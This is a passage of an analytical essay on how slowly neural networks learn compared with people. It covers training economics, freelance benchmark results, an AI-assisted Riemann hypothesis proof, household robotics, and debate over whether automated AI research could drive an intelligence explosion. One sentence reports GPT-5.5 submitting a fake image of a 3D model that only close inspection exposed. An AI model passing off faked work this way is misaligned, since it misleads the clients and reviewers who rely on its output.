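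largest affordable gap = number of tasks × (person's price − running cost) ÷ (examples a person needs × price of an example)

Here that is 2 million × $40 ÷ $10,000, or 8,000. A network that needed 8,000 times as many examples as a person would just break even. But the result is very different if one of the assumptions changes:

| What changes | Training cost per task | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|
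| Nothing | $5 | $15 |
| Customers need the task only 20,000 times a year | $500 | $510 |
| Each example costs $5,000 | $250 | $260 |
| The task changes every month | $60 | $70 |
| Running the network costs $60 a task | $5 | $65 |

In each of the last four cases, the person is cheaper. Faster learning would help with rare tasks, expensive examples and frequent changes, but not with high running costs, which can be substantial. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and cost an average of $26.54 per task on one set of tests.

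The monthly case is too pessimistic for many jobs, because a developer doesn't have to retrain a model whenever something changes. If a tax rate goes up, adding a sentence to the model's input is enough. Opponents who adapt are a harder problem. Bouchard recounts a conjecture among top StarCraft players that AlphaStar stopped rising within its league because the same few hundred people kept playing against it and learned how to beat it, while AlphaStar's parameters stayed fixed.

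Knoche thinks that even a permanent hundredfold disadvantage in learning would not prevent rapid automation. People would keep the work that costs more to automate than it pays in wages and changes faster than a model can adapt. Patel points out that the amount of such work depends more on the nature of jobs than on AI. He counts software engineering among the jobs that regularly bring problems unlike anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

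### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can do freelance work that clients have paid for. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, describes how it works. The index has 240 projects from the freelancing site Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project. Human reviewers compare the AI system's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

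| Date | Best system | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some of the earlier improvement came from the harness. In July, a second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and sent it back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50.

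These budgets show why success rates matter for cost. The projects were worth a little over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 every time, each acceptable result would have cost:

$150 ÷ 0.161 ≈ $930

That is more than the average project was worth. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same spending would come to about $360. Someone also has to check which results are acceptable, and this is hard to automate. According to 新智元, AI reviewers used in place of people overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model itself.

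So the best system went from failing nearly every project to completing two in five within 13 months, although networks still learn slowly during training. But freelance projects come with a written brief and all the necessary files, so these projects leave out much of what an employee has to know. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

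### A proof that nobody could have put in the training data

The argument that training costs can be spread over many uses applies best to common tasks. Original research seems to remain work for people, because nobody can collect examples of a discovery that hasn't happened. In November 2025 Bouchard asked why language models, with about a billion users and nearly all of human writing to draw on, had not produced a single correct new idea in any academic field. Bouchard doubted that even a million times more training would change this.

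A year later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof takes up about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

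Progress on the Riemann hypothesis was very fast. The hypothesis says that the infinitely many non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), AI had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis and human experts had worked through the argument. The full proof followed a month later.

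Bouchard's claim about new ideas was therefore wrong, and a system that learns slowly in training can do more than repeat common tasks. Alpöge guided the search, moving it from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together, but he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable field, however, because a proof checker can check as many attempts as a developer can afford to run and never accepts a wrong step. Each example costs almost nothing, so by the formula for the largest affordable gap, a network can be extremely inefficient and still succeed.

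### Housework

Slow learning is a problem for household robots because every hour of practice takes an hour of a real machine's time. Even after millions of hours of demonstrations, robots can't reliably tidy unfamiliar homes.

The cost of more demonstrations might not be the main obstacle. Suppose that 10,000 robots each work 2,000 hours a year under human control, at an invented cost of $50 an hour:

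10,000 × 2,000 × $50 = $1 billion

If the resulting robot served 100 million homes, the demonstrations would cost $10 per home. A company would pay that if it knew that 20 million hours were enough, but nobody knows how many hours a current network would need, or whether demonstrations in some homes would prepare it for the furniture and habits of others. A robot also has to be far more reliable than a program that writes proofs, because its failed attempts can break things or hurt people. Anthropic reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" with Fable 5.2, which may mean that general models will reduce the amount of practice robots need, but this is still far from a robot that can clean a house unsupervised.

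Some tasks have little training data and few customers. Bouchard mentions a factory worker who uses an obscure tool that appears in few or no online videos. A person can learn the tool from a colleague in an afternoon, but a developer would have to pay for new recordings and could spread the cost over only a handful of factories.

### Opposite lessons from the same gap

Bouchard thinks general intelligence is far off because nobody knows how to make a machine learn as efficiently as a person. Bouchard suggested that a best guess for the chance of it arriving before the end of 2032 might be under one in ten thousand. As one reason, Bouchard cited a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

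That calculation assumes developers would keep using the same methods at the same efficiency. Since then, they have moved much more of their computing power into later training, and their models have improved greatly, so reinforcement learning was not as close to its limit as Bouchard expected. Bouchard's argument about missing data has held up better, especially for work done in private, such as business negotiations.

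Byrnes also thinks an essential method is missing, but he expects that once somebody finds it, a single gaming graphics card will be enough to train a human-level system. He bases this guess mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain does, and partly on how little data the brain needs.

Other estimates make the guess look optimistic. A participant in one online debate about brain-like AI put the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $200,000 to buy. A graphics card that does 10¹⁴ operations a second would need:

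3 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 95 years

Memory is also a problem, because storing half a byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 50 terabytes, while a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes. Byrnes can be right only if most of the brain's activity and connections contribute little to its intelligence, or if a computer can get the same result much more compactly. He does believe that biological systems are full of detail that serves no useful purpose.

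Knoche replied to Byrnes on the forum LessWrong that nearly all the known ways to learn from less data use more computation. A larger network takes more computation to train, and so does one that simulates thousands of steps for every real one or rewrites its training text. Training language models on moving patterns before text was an exception, saving both data and computation. But Knoche expects such easy gains to run out, and doubts that the computation needed to train a generally intelligent system will fall to within a factor of 1,000 of what the best gaming card can do.

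The disagreement matters for policy because governments can track large data centres much more easily than gaming cards, so rules that limit access to computing power would lose most of their effect if Byrnes were right. Knoche's list of remedies is good evidence about where current research is heading, but weaker evidence against Byrnes, whose claim is about a method that nobody has discovered. Byrnes sees several signs that brains work differently from a very large language model, including that brains keep learning throughout life and that cortical circuits look nothing like transformer layers.

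Byrnes has also objected that his view is compatible with Bouchard's, since both think current methods lack something fundamental. They differ over how soon someone might find it. It could happen next year or in fifty years, and the size of the gap is almost no help in predicting when.

Nathan Lambert replied to Patel's essay by comparing the concern with sample efficiency to the bad career strategy of working on one's weaknesses instead of making the most of one's strengths. He argued that the brain proves efficient learning is possible, but that copying it might take $100 trillion of research, while the methods developers already have are certain to produce very powerful systems. Patel agreed that companies should continue with what works, but answered that studying the difference in learning efficiency still helps to predict what AI will and won't be able to do. He added that a system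 with human learning efficiency and a computer's speed and memory would be far more frightening than today's models.

### Can slow learners invent fast learning?

According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, AI companies plan to handle the jobs they can't cover with training data by first automating AI research and then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

One of Patel's readers called this circular, because it relies on systems that lack human-like learning to work out how such learning is done. Bouchard had similarly objected that research changes constantly, so a system that can't adapt from a small amount of data can't do research the way a person does.

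Another reader answered that an inefficient system could still find an efficient method, as evolution did when it produced the human brain without being able to learn anything the way a person does. The first reader replied that evolution succeeded by building a different kind of system, not by running an inefficient one for longer. But the companies also intend to build a different kind of system. Their automated researchers would design a new learning method, and would not need to use it themselves during the search.

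The plan is therefore circular only if research on learning methods requires fast learning. This research suits slow learners in some ways, because a new method can be written as a short program, tested on a computer and measured by how much data it needs. An AI system can therefore make many attempts and get clear results. The AI system Qiushi Engine has led one track of BabyLM, a contest in learning language from limited data, though its grammar score was far below an adult's. So AI systems can already compete with people at this research, but they have not yet produced the breakthrough that the plan needs.

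### Would a shortage of data stop AI from improving itself?

The most detailed defence of the plan is *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Forethought considers one driven by better software alone, without many more chips. It would begin roughly when a company's AI systems could make as much research progress without humans as its human researchers could without AI.

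Forethought worries least about having too little data. Better software means getting the same abilities from less data and computing power, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

Data quality is a bigger concern. Developers now improve their data largely by collecting what the best people know, which will no longer help once AI surpasses those people. Reinforcement learning and using more computation per answer can still produce better examples than any person could write, but this is harder than paying an expert to write them.

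Forethought calls another obstacle the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because they were trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. If an AI system invents a replacement, there will be no such material to train on. A person might understand the new method from one good paper, but a model with weak sample efficiency would not. AI systems that do research might therefore fall back below human level as soon as they had made their own knowledge obsolete. They could make up for this by generating millions of worked examples of the new method, but that would take time and computing power.

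According to Forethought, these obstacles would delay each step by about the same proportion, so progress could still speed up. For example, three successive advances that would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months if each took 50% longer. The total would rise from 21 months to 31.5, but each advance would still take half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if the obstacles more than doubled the length of the whole process.

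The example works only because the steps were already getting shorter. Progress speeds up in this way if r, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, is above 1. Some software improvements work only when developers also train with more computing power and data, and Forethought accepts that leaving out these improvements might cut r in half. An r of 1.5 would then become 0.75, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up. Forethought counts this as a shortage of computing power, not data, but it could still stop the explosion.

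The need for training data could also delay the start. Forethought concedes that if skills learned by reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly, developers may have to build training data for most parts of AI research, including judging which experiments are worth running. So the circularity objection has some force until AI systems become good researchers, even if it loses that force afterwards.

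#### From the data centre to other jobs

If the automated researchers did find a highly efficient learning method, it would still have to work on jobs outside AI research. Forethought expects it to, because learning methods transfer much better than trained networks do. AlphaZero's method, for example, worked for both chess and Go. Transformers were first used for processing text and now handle images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunter-gatherers, and people now use it to study string theory.

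These examples show that one method can work in many fields, but only the human example shows that one method can learn efficiently in all of them. AlphaZero needed tens of millions of games to learn chess alone, and it practised with perfect knowledge of the rules. EfficientZero V2 learned some Atari games faster than people but scored zero in Freeway. An automated researcher could similarly develop a method that learns quickly from code and mathematics but slowly from physical work. Forethought responds that companies could test each method on very different digital tasks, such as accounting software and online games, along with a few real-world tasks, and keep only the methods that transferred.

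A method as efficient as human learning would need little data by current standards. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Many companies would be reluctant to share such recordings, because their knowledge sets them apart from competitors. Forethought thinks AI developers could offer them a very high price, or train a separate model that only the company providing the data could use. Once one firm in an industry accepted, its competitors would find it hard to refuse. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the software explosion.
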